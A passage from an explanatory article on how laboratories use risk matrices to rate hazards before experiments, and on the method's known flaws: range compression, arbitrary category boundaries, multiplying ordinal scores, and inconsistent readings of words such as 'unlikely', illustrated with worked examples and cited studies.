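# Risk Matrices in Laboratory and Research Hazard Assessment, and Their Known Flaws

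## What a risk matrix is and how laboratories use one before an experiment

A risk matrix is a table for rating hazards. One axis lists categories of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and the other lists categories of severity, from a scratch to a death. Each cell gives a risk level, either as a word such as "medium" or as a number. A reviewer rates a hazard by choosing its likelihood and severity, then reading the level in the cell where they meet.

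Engineers, hospital managers and project planners use risk matrices. Universities and research institutes use them mainly in pre-experiment review, where someone assesses the hazards and precautions before an experiment may start. A newcomer can learn the method in minutes, which explains much of its popularity. It also has serious faults. Two risks of very different size can land in the same cell, and the smaller of two risks sometimes gets the higher rating.

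### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a flammable solvent, whether or not harm is likely. *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015), a guide from the American Chemical Society, treats hazards as intrinsic properties. Benzene, for example, causes cancer in humans, and no precaution changes that. A chemist who handles a small amount of it in a working fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user) faces the same hazard as one who pours it on an open bench, but a much smaller risk.

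*Risk assessment* (2020), a companion volume to the World Health Organization's biosafety manual, defines risk as the combination of how likely an incident is and how severe its consequences would be. The American Chemical Society is less consistent. Its glossary includes both likelihood and severity, but its chapter on evaluating hazards describes risk as the probability that a hazard leads to a bad consequence, without mentioning severity. A two-axis risk matrix needs the glossary's definition because one axis shows likelihood and the other shows severity.

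Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is over a stated unit, such as one run of the experiment or one year of work. WHO rates the likelihood of the incident, either an exposure to a biological agent or a release of it, while the American Chemical Society rates the likelihood of the whole chain of events that ends in the consequence. If a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle once in a hundred procedures, far fewer than one procedure in a hundred will end in a serious infection. A reviewer who pairs the likelihood of the prick with the severity of the infection overstates the risk, so the likelihood and severity ratings have to describe the same event.

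Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Most scales start from injury, but some institutions add other kinds of loss. The *Research Safety Risk Assessment Tool* (2026) from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also includes harm to the environment and to the institution's operations and reputation.

The last term is residual risk, which WHO defines as the risk that remains after the laboratory has applied its control measures. WHO calls the risk of the activity without any control measures the initial risk. On a form, residual risk is the second rating, which the reviewer gives after accounting for the planned precautions.

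### A review, step by step

The *Experimental Risk Assessment Guidance Tool* (2024), which the University of California, Riverside, wrote for its teaching laboratories, includes a typical form. Staff complete a new assessment for each new experiment that might be hazardous, and again when an experiment changes. The form has six boxes. UMBC's form for research laboratories has the same six and includes a filled-in example about hydrofluoric acid, which passes quickly through skin and destroys the tissue and bone beneath, sometimes before the victim feels pain.

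| Box on the form | Hydrofluoric acid example (UMBC) |
|---|---|
| Task, activity or chemical | Using hydrofluoric acid |
| Significant hazard | Severe burns with delayed tissue damage; exposure may cause no immediate pain |
| Potential consequence | Scarring, hospital stay, possibly death |
| Initial risk level | High |
| Control measures | A substitute if one exists; otherwise fume hood, protective clothing, training, no lone work, a first-aid kit for this acid |
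| Final risk level | Medium |

Laboratories first list the hazards. UC Riverside sorts them into chemical, biological, physical, ergonomic and electrical, and sends reviewers to the safety data sheet, in which a supplier describes a chemical's dangers. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a standard US reference on handling chemicals, criticizes many of these sheets for listing every conceivable health hazard without marking the ones a user is likely to meet, so someone in the laboratory has to identify those. The American Chemical Society recommends involving several people with different levels of experience, because beginners often do not know what they have overlooked.

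A reviewer also has to decide how finely to divide the work, because a single rating for a whole task can hide changes in risk between steps. UC San Diego's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation* gives the example of a needle. During setup, the needle is capped and unused, so an injury is rare and would be trivial. Once the researcher starts to use it, the likelihood rises to moderate, and the impact can range from minor to extreme depending on what the needle has touched.

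Next, the reviewer rates each hazard twice, once for likelihood and once for severity. UC Riverside suggests thinking about how often and how long people come into contact with the hazard, by what route (breathing, skin, swallowing), and who those people are. The two ratings together pick out a cell. UMBC's matrix has nine:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
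| High | Medium | High | High |
| Medium | Low/Medium | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Both universities then choose precautions using the hierarchy of controls from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, which ranks precautions by how effective they tend to be. Eliminating the hazard or substituting something milder comes first, followed by engineering controls such as fume hoods, administrative controls such as training and written procedures, and finally gloves and goggles. Some precautions reduce likelihood, some reduce severity, and a few reduce both. In the American Chemical Society's example, using only a few millilitres of benzene makes a fire unlikely and keeps it small if it happens, whereas drawing benzene from a 55-gallon drum makes a fire both more likely and more severe.

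The reviewer then rates the hazard again. In the hydrofluoric acid example, the level falls from high to medium. Death is a high-severity consequence, and the only "medium" cell in the high-severity column is the one for low likelihood. So unless a substitute has made the harm itself milder, whoever filled in the example must have judged that the hood, the clothing and the rules about working alone would make a serious injury unlikely. The form doesn't record that judgement, only the letters H and M.

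Both universities also tell reviewers that the final risk level should be lower than the initial one. This is a sensible aim for the precautions, but it is awkward as a rating instruction because reviewers know before they make the second rating that it has to be lower.

UC Riverside's guidance ends with the final risk level and doesn't cover approval. The National Research Council gives the person doing the experiment the main responsibility for the assessment and has the supervisor check and authorise it. Lane Community College's *Hazard Assessment* describes a longer process for student research in organic chemistry. The student's form goes, with the proposal and experimental procedure, to a laboratory coordinator and the Chemical Hygiene Officer, the employee who gives technical guidance on the institution's chemical safety plan. Under WHO's guidance, the assessment team approves the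 document before laboratory management sees it, and work begins once the laboratory has approval. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the laboratory adds precautions or stops the activity. New equipment, new staff or new knowledge about a pathogen should prompt a review of the assessment.

### Where the matrix came from and who uses it

The risk matrix came to laboratories from weapons engineering. Pells Consulting's *A Brief History of Risk Assessments* (2025) traces the first qualitative one to the 1984 edition of Military Standard 882, the US Department of Defense's safety management standard for its contractors. This is one consultant's account, and older tables may exist, but the matrix was in print by then. The matrix in the current edition, 882E, as shown in slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic,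 and a probability scale from improbable to frequent. It rates each combination as low, medium, serious or high. The Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360, first published in 1995, brought the same kind of table into general risk management, where organisations with no connection to weapons adopted it.

Chemistry laboratories began using risk matrices partly because of an explosion at Texas Tech University in January 2010 that seriously injured a graduate student. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that existing guidance on hazard evaluation suited industry but not academic research, and it asked the American Chemical Society to develop guidance for academic laboratories. The society's guide describes five main methods, including checklists and "what-if" questioning, and has an appendix on risk rating with sample scales and matrices.

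WHO describes a matrix for work with biological agents that rates likelihood as rare, unlikely, possible, likely or almost certain, and severity as negligible, minor, moderate, major or severe. "Severe" means a potential death, permanent disability or serious environmental damage. The resulting risk levels are also words. The *Laboratory Health and Safety Risk Assessment Matrix*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) provides for soil laboratories, uses numbers. A reviewer rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two, and a colour key sorts the scores, which run from 1 to 25, into five levels from acceptable to very high. FAO calls the product the "quantitative value" of the risk, a much stronger claim than WHO makes for its verbal levels.

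In Kennesaw State University's *Risk Assessment for Laboratory Procedures* (2021), reviewers assign scores from 0 to 5, and a procedure with a result under 15 can go ahead with routine precautions, though the person in charge can raise or lower the result to fit the situation. Kent State University's *Risk Assessment* lists risk rating as one of several tools each laboratory can choose from, and notes that it takes more training than the others.

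This variety is possible because the law, at least in the United States, seems to leave the format open. Since 1991 a federal rule has required every laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals to have a written chemical hygiene plan that protects its staff. The National Research Council's account of the rule mentions no matrix or rating scale. Oregon goes further and mandates hazard assessments, but the University of Oregon designed its own *Laboratory Hazard Assessment Form* (2024), which refers users to the American Chemical Society for assessment methods. WHO's templates are optional, and laboratories may use numerical or mixed methods instead. The military is stricter. The U.S. Air Force (2014), in a briefing on 882E, quotes the rule that the standard's definitions and risk codes "shall be used" unless officials formally approve an alternative.

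### Why the format suits laboratories

Laboratories have mostly adopted the matrix by choice, for practical reasons. Research changes from week to week. A chemist may swap a solvent or double a quantity because of yesterday's result, and a method that takes a month of analysis would always lag behind the work. The American Chemical Society's task force wanted intuitive tools that can keep a rapid pace, and a matrix fits that description.

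A risk matrix can also be used without accident data. Nobody has accident statistics for a reaction that no one has run before, but a chemist who could not defend a figure of 1 in 700 can still call an accident "unlikely". The University of Illinois, which describes the matrix as a commonly used tool, says that judging likelihood and severity will always be somewhat subjective and depend on experience, and offers such tools as a way to make the process more objective. How well they do this has to be tested, since people who agree on the word "unlikely" may have quite different frequencies in mind.

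Finally, the completed form leaves a written record, unlike a conversation at the bench. The task force wanted assessments that could become part of the research record and that other people could use. After a near miss, a supervisor can check the form to see which hazards the reviewer listed and which precautions were supposed to be in place.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a doctoral student plans to heat a reactive mixture in a flammable solvent, using ordinary glassware, and expects to repeat the run many times. The review identifies three hazards. Hazard A is a cut from broken glass, which happens in 1 run in 20 and needs first aid. Hazard B is a solvent fire, which happens in 1 run in 500 and causes serious burns. Hazard C is an explosion, which happens in 1 run in 20,000 and kills the student. The probabilities are also invented, and a real reviewer would not know the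 true frequencies behind the ratings.

The laboratory uses a 5 by 5 matrix and, like FAO, multiplies the two ratings. Its scales look like this:

| Rating | Likelihood per run | Severity | Harm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 1 in 10 | Death | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Permanent disability | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Serious injury, such as burns that need hospital care | 100 |
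| 2 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Injury that needs a doctor | 10 |
| 1 | Below 1 in 10,000 | First aid | 1 |

Each step up the likelihood scale is a factor of ten. According to another set of slides from NDIA, most steps between probability levels in an earlier edition of the military standard, 882D, were also factors of ten, but one went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

The harm values also rise tenfold at each step, but they are value judgements. Somebody could count how often the glass breaks over enough runs, but counting can't show that a death is as bad as a hundred serious burn injuries or ten thousand small cuts, as the right-hand column implies. Reasonable people could reject those values. Some would say that no number of cuts adds up to a death, and others would rate permanent disability much closer to death. The column is included because giving each harm a size lets us calculate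 a hazard's expected harm (its probability multiplied by the size of the harm) and compare it with the matrix's rating.

Hazard A, at 1 in 20, falls in likelihood band 4. With severity 1 it scores 4. Hazard B falls in band 3 and has severity 3, for a score of 9. Hazard C is rarer than 1 in 10,000, which puts it in band 1, and with severity 5 it scores 5. The completed matrix looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
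|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 (hazard A) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 (hazard B) | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (hazard C) |

By score the solvent fire comes first, and the fatal explosion sits one point above the cut finger.

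## Choosing the categories and the numbers on the scales

Before the student in the worked example could rate a hazard, someone at the laboratory had to choose how many categories each scale would have, where each category would end and which numbers to print beside them. The student sees only the finished table, but these choices can change which hazard is rated worst, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

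### How many categories, and where they end

A three-level scale like UMBC's is easier to use than a five-level one because a reviewer only has to tell low from medium and medium from high, but it puts more dissimilar hazards in the same category. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that a scale with an even number of levels has no neutral middle, so the reviewer has to lean toward one end. He also suggests that because people avoid the ends of a scale, a designer might sometimes add a more extreme level to compensate.

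Some evidence of how strong that habit is comes from the oil and gas industry. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and got 527 results. They dropped the 120 published before 2000, kept those that both recommended the matrix as a best practice and demonstrated one, and removed repeats of the same example, which left 30. These aren't a random sample of what companies do, but the people who published them thought them good enough to recommend.

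Six of the 30 papers listed more than 15 rated outcomes each, enough to show how people had used the scales. In those six, 83% of the likelihood ratings and 52% of the consequence ratings fell between the top and bottom categories. Thomas and colleagues take the 83% as confirmation that raters favor the middle categories, but it is weak confirmation. Ratings spread evenly across a five-point scale would fall in the middle three categories 60% of the time, more often than the consequence ratings did. Hazards that really are moderate would also produce the same pattern.

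Category boundaries also cause trouble when they overlap or leave gaps. The matrix that Thomas and colleagues studied most closely came from a 2010 article in the trade magazine *World Oil*, which presented it as typical of the industry. In its original form, one cost category ran from 1 to 5 million dollars and another from 2 to 20 million, so a loss of 3 million fitted both. Krisper found a gap in the guidance of a car safety standard. One exposure level is for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next is for situations that an average driver meets once a month or more, which leaves no obvious place for something that happens six times a year. Organisations can also define the same word differently, which makes the problem worse. "Frequent" means more than once a year in one of the 30 oil papers and more than once in ten years in another.

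Even when categories don't overlap, their boundaries can be set in different places. Thomas and colleagues removed the overlaps from the drilling example, then tested how much the placement of the boundaries matters. In the example, a well loses drilling fluid, and each of three possible outcomes has a likelihood rating and a cost rating from 1 to 6.

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed cost | Likelihood rating × cost rating | Score |
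|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 | 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 | 12 |

They kept the lowest likelihood category at 1% or less and made each later boundary a constant multiple of the one before. A multiple of 2 gives boundaries at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16%, and a multiple of 3 gives 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81%. They then ranked the three outcomes using different multiples. With a multiple of 2.15, the well-control problem came first. At 2.20 it came last, and the other two tied for first. At 2.25 the severe loss of fluid came first and the blowout last.

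Raising the multiplier between category boundaries from 2.15 to 2.20 moved one boundary from 9.9% to 10.6%, so the well-control problem, at 10%, dropped a category even though nothing about the well had changed. Raising it to 2.25 moved another boundary past 5%, and the blowout dropped a category too. Moving the cost boundaries instead did not change the ranking. The example is small, and its round probabilities happen to lie close to the boundaries that moved. But real reviewers also like round numbers, and a laboratory has no obvious reason to prefer a boundary at 9.9% to one at 10.6%.

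Category boundaries can also give people an incentive to score a hazard lower. In the car industry's hazard analysis, according to Krisper, moving a borderline case from the strictest safety class to the one below halves the development effort. A research group that needs extra approval above a certain score has a similar but weaker incentive.

### Range compression

All risks in the same cell of a matrix get the same rating, however much they differ. In the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats such as floods and pandemics, most likelihood bands span a factor of five, for example 1% to 5%. If that band were paired with a severity band of £1 million to £10 million in damage, the smallest risk in the cell would be a 1% chance of losing £1 million, an expected loss of £10,000. The largest would be a 5% chance of losing £10 million, an expected loss of £500,000, which is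 fifty times as much.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called this fault range compression. In any closed cell, the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible risk is the width of one band multiplied by the width of the other, so two tenfold bands allow a hundredfold difference. In the worked example, the likelihood bands are tenfold and "serious injury" could cover anything from one night in hospital to months of skin grafts, so the cell that holds the solvent fire could easily span a hundredfold difference in risk.

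Open-ended categories put no limit on how much the risks they group together can differ. The laboratory's lowest likelihood category is "below 1 in 10,000", so an explosion that happens once in 20,000 runs gets the same rating as one that happens once in 20 million. Thomas and colleagues point out that the drilling matrix puts every loss above 20 million dollars in its top category. A loss of 50 billion dollars, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score of 6 as a loss about 2,500 times smaller.

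Narrower bands reduce the compression, but they soon become finer than a laboratory can judge. To keep the risks in a closed cell within a factor of four, the likelihood and severity bands can each be no wider than twofold. Covering likelihoods from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 takes three tenfold categories or ten twofold ones. A chemist without accident data can perhaps tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, but can hardly tell 1 in 400 from 1 in 800.

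The numbers beside the categories add another distortion, because they usually go up by one while the real quantities go up by much more. Thomas and colleagues measured this with the "lie factor", adapted from Edward Tufte's work on misleading graphics. It is the relative rise in the real quantity between two categories divided by the relative rise in the score, so a factor of 1 means that the two rise in proportion. In the drilling matrix, the middle of cost category 3 is $625,000 and the middle of category 4 is $3 million, a rise of 380%. The score rises from 3 to 4, or 33%, so the lie factor is about 11.4.

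They reported average lie factors for nine of the 30 papers, and all nine had a factor above 1 on at least one axis. The averages on the cost axis ranged from 1 to 745. They could calculate averages on the likelihood axis for only five papers, and these ranged from 3 to 5,935. They left out the open-ended top categories, which would have made the averages infinite.

The biggest numbers look more alarming than they should, because a few very wide steps can dominate an average and because the factor only measures the error of treating a 4 as a third more than a 3. Reviewers make that error when they multiply the 4 by another rating, but not when they take it to mean "the next category up."

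### Why the product has no fixed meaning

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Krisper explains the problem using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. School grades are ordinal. Temperatures in degrees Celsius are on an interval scale, where differences are meaningful, so the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. Weights and probabilities are on ratio scales, where multiplication is meaningful too, so a 4% chance is twice a 2% chance. A reviewer who turns a probability into a rating moves from a ratio scale to an ordinal one and loses the information that makes multiplication valid. Krisper observes that few people would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but that multiplying the ratings seems reasonable once digits replace the words.

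The answer therefore depends on which numbers the designers picked. If the numbers only put the categories in order, any set in the right order is equally valid, and a sound conclusion should hold for all of them. Krisper lists several sets that designers use for the same five categories. Here are some of them applied to the three hazards from the worked example, along with a mixed scheme that gives extra weight to severity.

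| Labels for the five categories | Cut (A) | Fire (B) | Explosion (C) | Worst hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Fire |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Fire |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (low scores are worse) | 10 | 9 | 5 | Explosion |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 | Fire and explosion tie |
| 1 to 5 for likelihood; 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for severity | 4 | 12 | 16 | Explosion |

The ratings are identical in every row. With labels that start at 0, a fatal explosion can score zero, the same as a cut finger. Another set on the list, which runs from −2 to 2, is worse. It gives a rare and trivial harm a score of −2 × −2 = 4, the same as a near-certain death (2 × 2).

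With the example's harm values, the expected harm per run is 0.05 for the cut, 0.2 for the fire and 0.5 for the explosion. Two rows of the table put the explosion first, but their labels could still put a different set of hazards in the wrong order.

Thomas and colleagues found the same dependence in the drilling example. In five of their 30 papers the scales run downwards, so 1 is the worst rating and the lowest product marks the greatest risk. When they reversed the scales in this way, the severe loss of fluid scored 6, the well-control problem 8 and the blowout 5. This moved the blowout to first place from last, where the more common upward scales had put it. On their assumed costs, the blowout also has the largest expected loss, at $2.5 million against roughly $1.2 million for each of the others.

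Reversing both six-point scales changes a hazard's ratings from a and b to 7 − a and 7 − b. The new product is 49 − 7(a + b) + ab, which depends on the sum of the old ratings as well as their product, so reversal can change how hazards rank. If the ratings were added instead, the new sum would be 14 − (a + b), which depends only on the old sum, and the order from most to least serious would stay the same.

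Adding also fits the way most designers build their scales. In the worked example, each step is a factor of ten on both axes, so moving up one step in likelihood and down one in severity leaves the expected harm unchanged. The five cells on the diagonal from frequent cuts to rare deaths therefore hold risks of roughly the same size, apart from the cell in the open-ended category for rare events. Adding the ratings gives each of these cells a 6, while multiplying gives them 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The solvent fire scores 9 and the explosion 5 only because the fire is in the middle cell and the explosion is in a corner.

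The car industry's hazard analysis adds ranks on roughly logarithmic scales, where each step covers a constant factor. Adding ranks works only if the steps are equal factors on both axes, so a laboratory has to assign harm values to its severity levels, like those in the worked example. Its numbers are then more than ordinal, and it could work with the probabilities and harm values directly.

### Linear scores in five laboratories

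Some laboratory risk assessments multiply 1-to-5 ratings. For example, Fatemi, Dehdashti and Jannati (2022), in *Implementation of Chemical Health, Safety, and Environmental Risk Assessment in Laboratories*, studied five laboratories at a medical sciences university in Iran. They inspected the rooms with a 131-item checklist, interviewed people who worked there, and looked up the properties of 54 chemicals. They rated probability and severity from 1 to 5 for each chemical, separately for health, safety and the environment, and multiplied the two ratings. They call this standard linear scaling.

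They then divided the scores into five equal bands. Scores up to 5 are "very low", an acceptable risk that needs no control measures. Scores above 20 are "very high" and call for measures immediately. Of the 25 cells in the matrix, ten fall in the lowest band, and seven, four, three and one fall in the successive bands above it. Only a hazard rated 5 on both scales can be "very high". A hazard with a likelihood of 1 always falls in the lowest band, whatever its severity, because its score cannot exceed 5.

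Asbestos, for example, was given a health probability of 1 and a severity of 5, which makes its risk "very low". Sodium cyanide scores 1 × 4 = 4 for health, and citric acid, the acid in lemons, scores 2 × 2 = 4. The laboratories may well handle cyanide so seldom and so carefully that the chance of harm is tiny. But someone who sees only the scores can't tell that cyanide's 4 depends on precautions continuing to work, while citric acid's doesn't. Under the same bands, the fatal explosion in the worked example would be acceptable without further measures.

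Hydrochloric, nitric and sulfuric acid, formaldehyde and sodium hydroxide top the health list, each with a score of 25. This ranking is useful to a safety office with a limited budget, and the study shows that a small team can rate a whole stockroom this way. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because Fatemi and colleagues didn't compare them with accidents or illnesses, have a second team repeat the ratings, or try a different scale.

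Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The table rates butanol's environmental risk 4 and 4 but gives it a score of 8. If the ratings are correct, the score should be 16, and the risk would be "high" instead of "low". The abstract says that 9.3% of health risks were moderate or worse, but the results give the same figure for "very high" risks alone. Such errors are easy to make in a table of 162 products, and giving each chemical a single score makes them hard to notice.

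Besides its sample rating scales, the American Chemical Society's guide includes a method that does not multiply likelihood by severity. Its template for writing operating procedures has a column with two questions, about what is most likely to go wrong and what the most severe consequences would be, "even if unlikely". In the guide's example, a new graduate student plans to use carbon monoxide, which is toxic and extremely flammable. The answers, written as sentences, are that a poor connection could cause a leak and that a laboratory without fire alarms or sprinklers could suffer catastrophic damage. The template therefore records the unlikely disaster separately from the likely failure. The method takes time, and the guide suggests that people practise on simpler methods first. It also produces no ranking, so a department with forty experiments to compare would need another method.

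### Labels that show the size of the steps

A laboratory that keeps numbers on its scales can at least choose ones that show readers how far apart the categories are. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public. The hazards were hypothetical floods labelled "risk A" and "risk B". Each person saw the risks in one format and answered questions about them. The 18 harder questions required comparisons, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more. To answer these, people had to understand that the values rose fivefold from one category to the next.

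In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells got larger towards the dangerous corner, or a short paragraph of text. The average scores were all between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, by about half a question. The standard matrix, which most laboratories use, showed no reliable advantage over the text. This is a poor result for a format whose main claimed advantage is that people understand it at a glance, although the text covered only two risks and a paragraph about twenty would not be as easy to follow.

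The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels. Half saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both halves that each level was five times the one before. People with the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.61 correct answers out of 18, and people with the 1-to-625 labels averaged 10.39. This was by far the largest effect in either experiment.

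Part of the gain from the growing labels could be trivial, because some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read that almost straight off the axis. When Sutherland and colleagues removed those questions and repeated the analysis, the gain shrank a little but remained large. The gain also didn't depend on the matrix. People who read plain text with the growing labels and a separate key scored 10.91 on average, about the same as those who had a standard matrix with the same labels and key, so the numbers seem to account for most of the gain.

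Results for matrices and text were closer in this experiment. On the 18 comparison questions, neither matrix was significantly better than text in pairwise tests. When the researchers added the easier questions, such as which risk was more likely, both matrices were ahead of text by one to one and a half questions out of 24.

How far these results apply to a chemistry department is uncertain. The participants only read ratings, whereas a laboratory reviewer also has to make them. Fewer than a third had used risk matrices before, and those who had did comparatively well with the standard format, perhaps because they were used to it. But scientific training doesn't remove the difficulty of reading logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

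People were slightly worse at reading off a risk's category with the growing labels, and more of them preferred the familiar 1 to 5 (42%) than the new numbers (35%). Even with the better labels, the average participant got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

A more serious objection is that 625 looks like a measurement. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment seem precise, but they consider vague words the greater danger. Their case is good for likelihood, because the bands in the National Risk Register are probability ranges and the numbers only show how the bands are spaced. The register's impact scale, however, is ordinal. Printing 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 beside "limited", "minor", "moderate", "significant" and "catastrophic" implies that a catastrophic flood is 625 times as bad as a limited one, and someone would have to defend that figure.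 A laboratory that used the same numbers for severity, with death one category above permanent disability, would be claiming that a death is five times as bad as a permanent disability.

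## Rating likelihood and severity, and why raters disagree

Once the scales are set, the student has to rate each hazard on them. Unlike in the worked example, where the probabilities were given, a real reviewer has to estimate them, and two careful reviewers can give the same hazard very different ratings.

### Likelihood without a record

Severity tends to be easier to rate than likelihood. Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, describe hazard studies at chemical plants where teams usually pick a severity category easily but can argue at length over the frequency. Some plants define their frequency categories by whether the event has ever happened on the site or anywhere in the industry. A new experiment has no such record. Pickering and Cowley (2010) point out in *Risk Matrices* that even established workplaces rarely have enough accidents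 to calculate a rate.

Parts of a new experiment have been done before. Chemists have heated flammable solvents in glassware for generations, so the student can ask colleagues how often glass breaks and whether anyone in the department has had a solvent fire. But the explosion depends on the reactive mixture, which is new, so the student has the least evidence about the hazard that could kill someone.

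A series of experiments without an accident is weaker evidence of a low likelihood than people tend to think. If the true chance of a fire is 1 in 500 per run, a student has a 94% chance of completing 30 runs without one. Showing with 95% confidence that fires are rarer than 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 runs without a fire. Showing the same for explosions at 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 runs without an explosion.

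### Per run, per year or per laboratory

A likelihood also needs a unit, such as per year or per journey. In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of Provan and Rae's podcast on safety research, Provan puts an Australian's chance of dying in a road accident at something like 1 in 10,000 per year. For someone who makes 1,000 journeys a year, that is about 1 in 10 million per journey. Most people would choose different likelihood words for the two figures, even though both describe the same driving.

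The unit can even change which hazard ranks worst. Suppose the student and nine others each do 100 runs a year, and the form just says "likelihood". One reviewer takes this to mean the chance of an accident in a single run, another the chance of at least one in a year of the student's runs, and a third the chance of at least one in a year of the whole group's runs. All three use the bands and severity ratings from the worked example.

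| Unit | Cut (A) | Fire (B) | Explosion (C) | Worst hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Fire |
| One student's year (100 runs) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Fire and explosion tie |
| The group's year (1,000 runs) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Explosion |

The explosion has the largest expected harm in every row. The order of the scores changes partly because the likelihood scale has a top category. Over a year, the cut and the fire both reach it, so their likelihood ratings can't rise further, while the explosion's rating continues to rise.

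A laboratory that wants yearly ratings therefore needs yearly bands, with top bands for events that happen several times a year. Those top bands have to be frequencies, because a probability can't exceed 100%. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), the scoring guide of an NHS trust, recommends frequency wherever staff can identify one, and mentions probability as an option for risks that last only a limited time. A project with a planned number of runs fits that description quite well. Either unit can work, but the form has to state which one it uses and use it for every hazard on the page.

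### What people mean by "unlikely"

Many forms offer words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, has used a fixed vocabulary for probability for years, and psychologists have tested how people read it. On this scale, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

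Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded so that every probability term appeared often enough. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the probability term in every sentence. One of these groups saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower one.

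When the sentences did not include numbers, the median best estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For "very unlikely", that is more than three times the highest value the IPCC intended. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, and nearly two-thirds put at least some of the terms in the wrong order. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences.

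The figures for the "unlikely" words may be somewhat inflated because several of those sentences contained a double negative, such as a statement that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would have answered at the wrong end of the slider. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, so this probably isn't the main cause. A later study by Budescu's team in 24 countries found much the same pattern, according to Fordham University, with most people taking "very likely" to mean around 70%.

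The volunteers interpreted words someone else had written, as a safety officer does when reading a student's form. The experiment didn't test how people choose a word to express their own belief, as the student does. Its scale also wouldn't work in a laboratory. The IPCC's "unlikely" includes a 30% chance, but no chemist would call a fire in three runs out of ten unlikely. On a laboratory form, the word has to mean something like 1 in 1,000, and if the form gives no numbers, each reader has to work that out.

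Severity can also affect the likelihood rating, although the two are supposed to be separate judgements. Budescu and colleagues cite research by Patt and Schrag, who found that people interpret probability words differently depending on how severe the event is. A reviewer thinking about a death may therefore not mean the same thing by "unlikely" as one thinking about a cut.

Raters also disagree when an event is vaguely described. In an example from Budescu and colleagues, two people may give different probabilities for "a large abrupt transition" in an ocean current only because they disagree about what counts as large. Similarly, one reviewer may take "solvent fire" to mean a flash in the neck of a flask that goes out by itself, while another pictures a fire that reaches the student.

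### The most probable result or the worst credible one

Most accidents can end in several ways, so a reviewer who has to choose one severity category must also choose one outcome. Gloucestershire Hospitals, another NHS trust, tells its staff to assess the most likely scenario, not the worst case. Its guide gives the example of a patient falling on a ward. A fall usually does no harm but occasionally breaks a hip, and the score depends on which outcome the member of staff has in mind.

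The worked example avoided this problem by giving every solvent fire the same result. Suppose instead that 1,000 such fires would cause 800 burns that need a doctor, 170 that need hospital care, 25 permanent disabilities and 5 deaths. The average harm per fire is still 100, the value for a serious injury, so the expected harm per run is unchanged, but the rating now depends on which result the reviewer picks.

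| What the reviewer rates | Likelihood per run | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fire as a serious injury, as before | 3 (1 in 500) | 3 | 9 |
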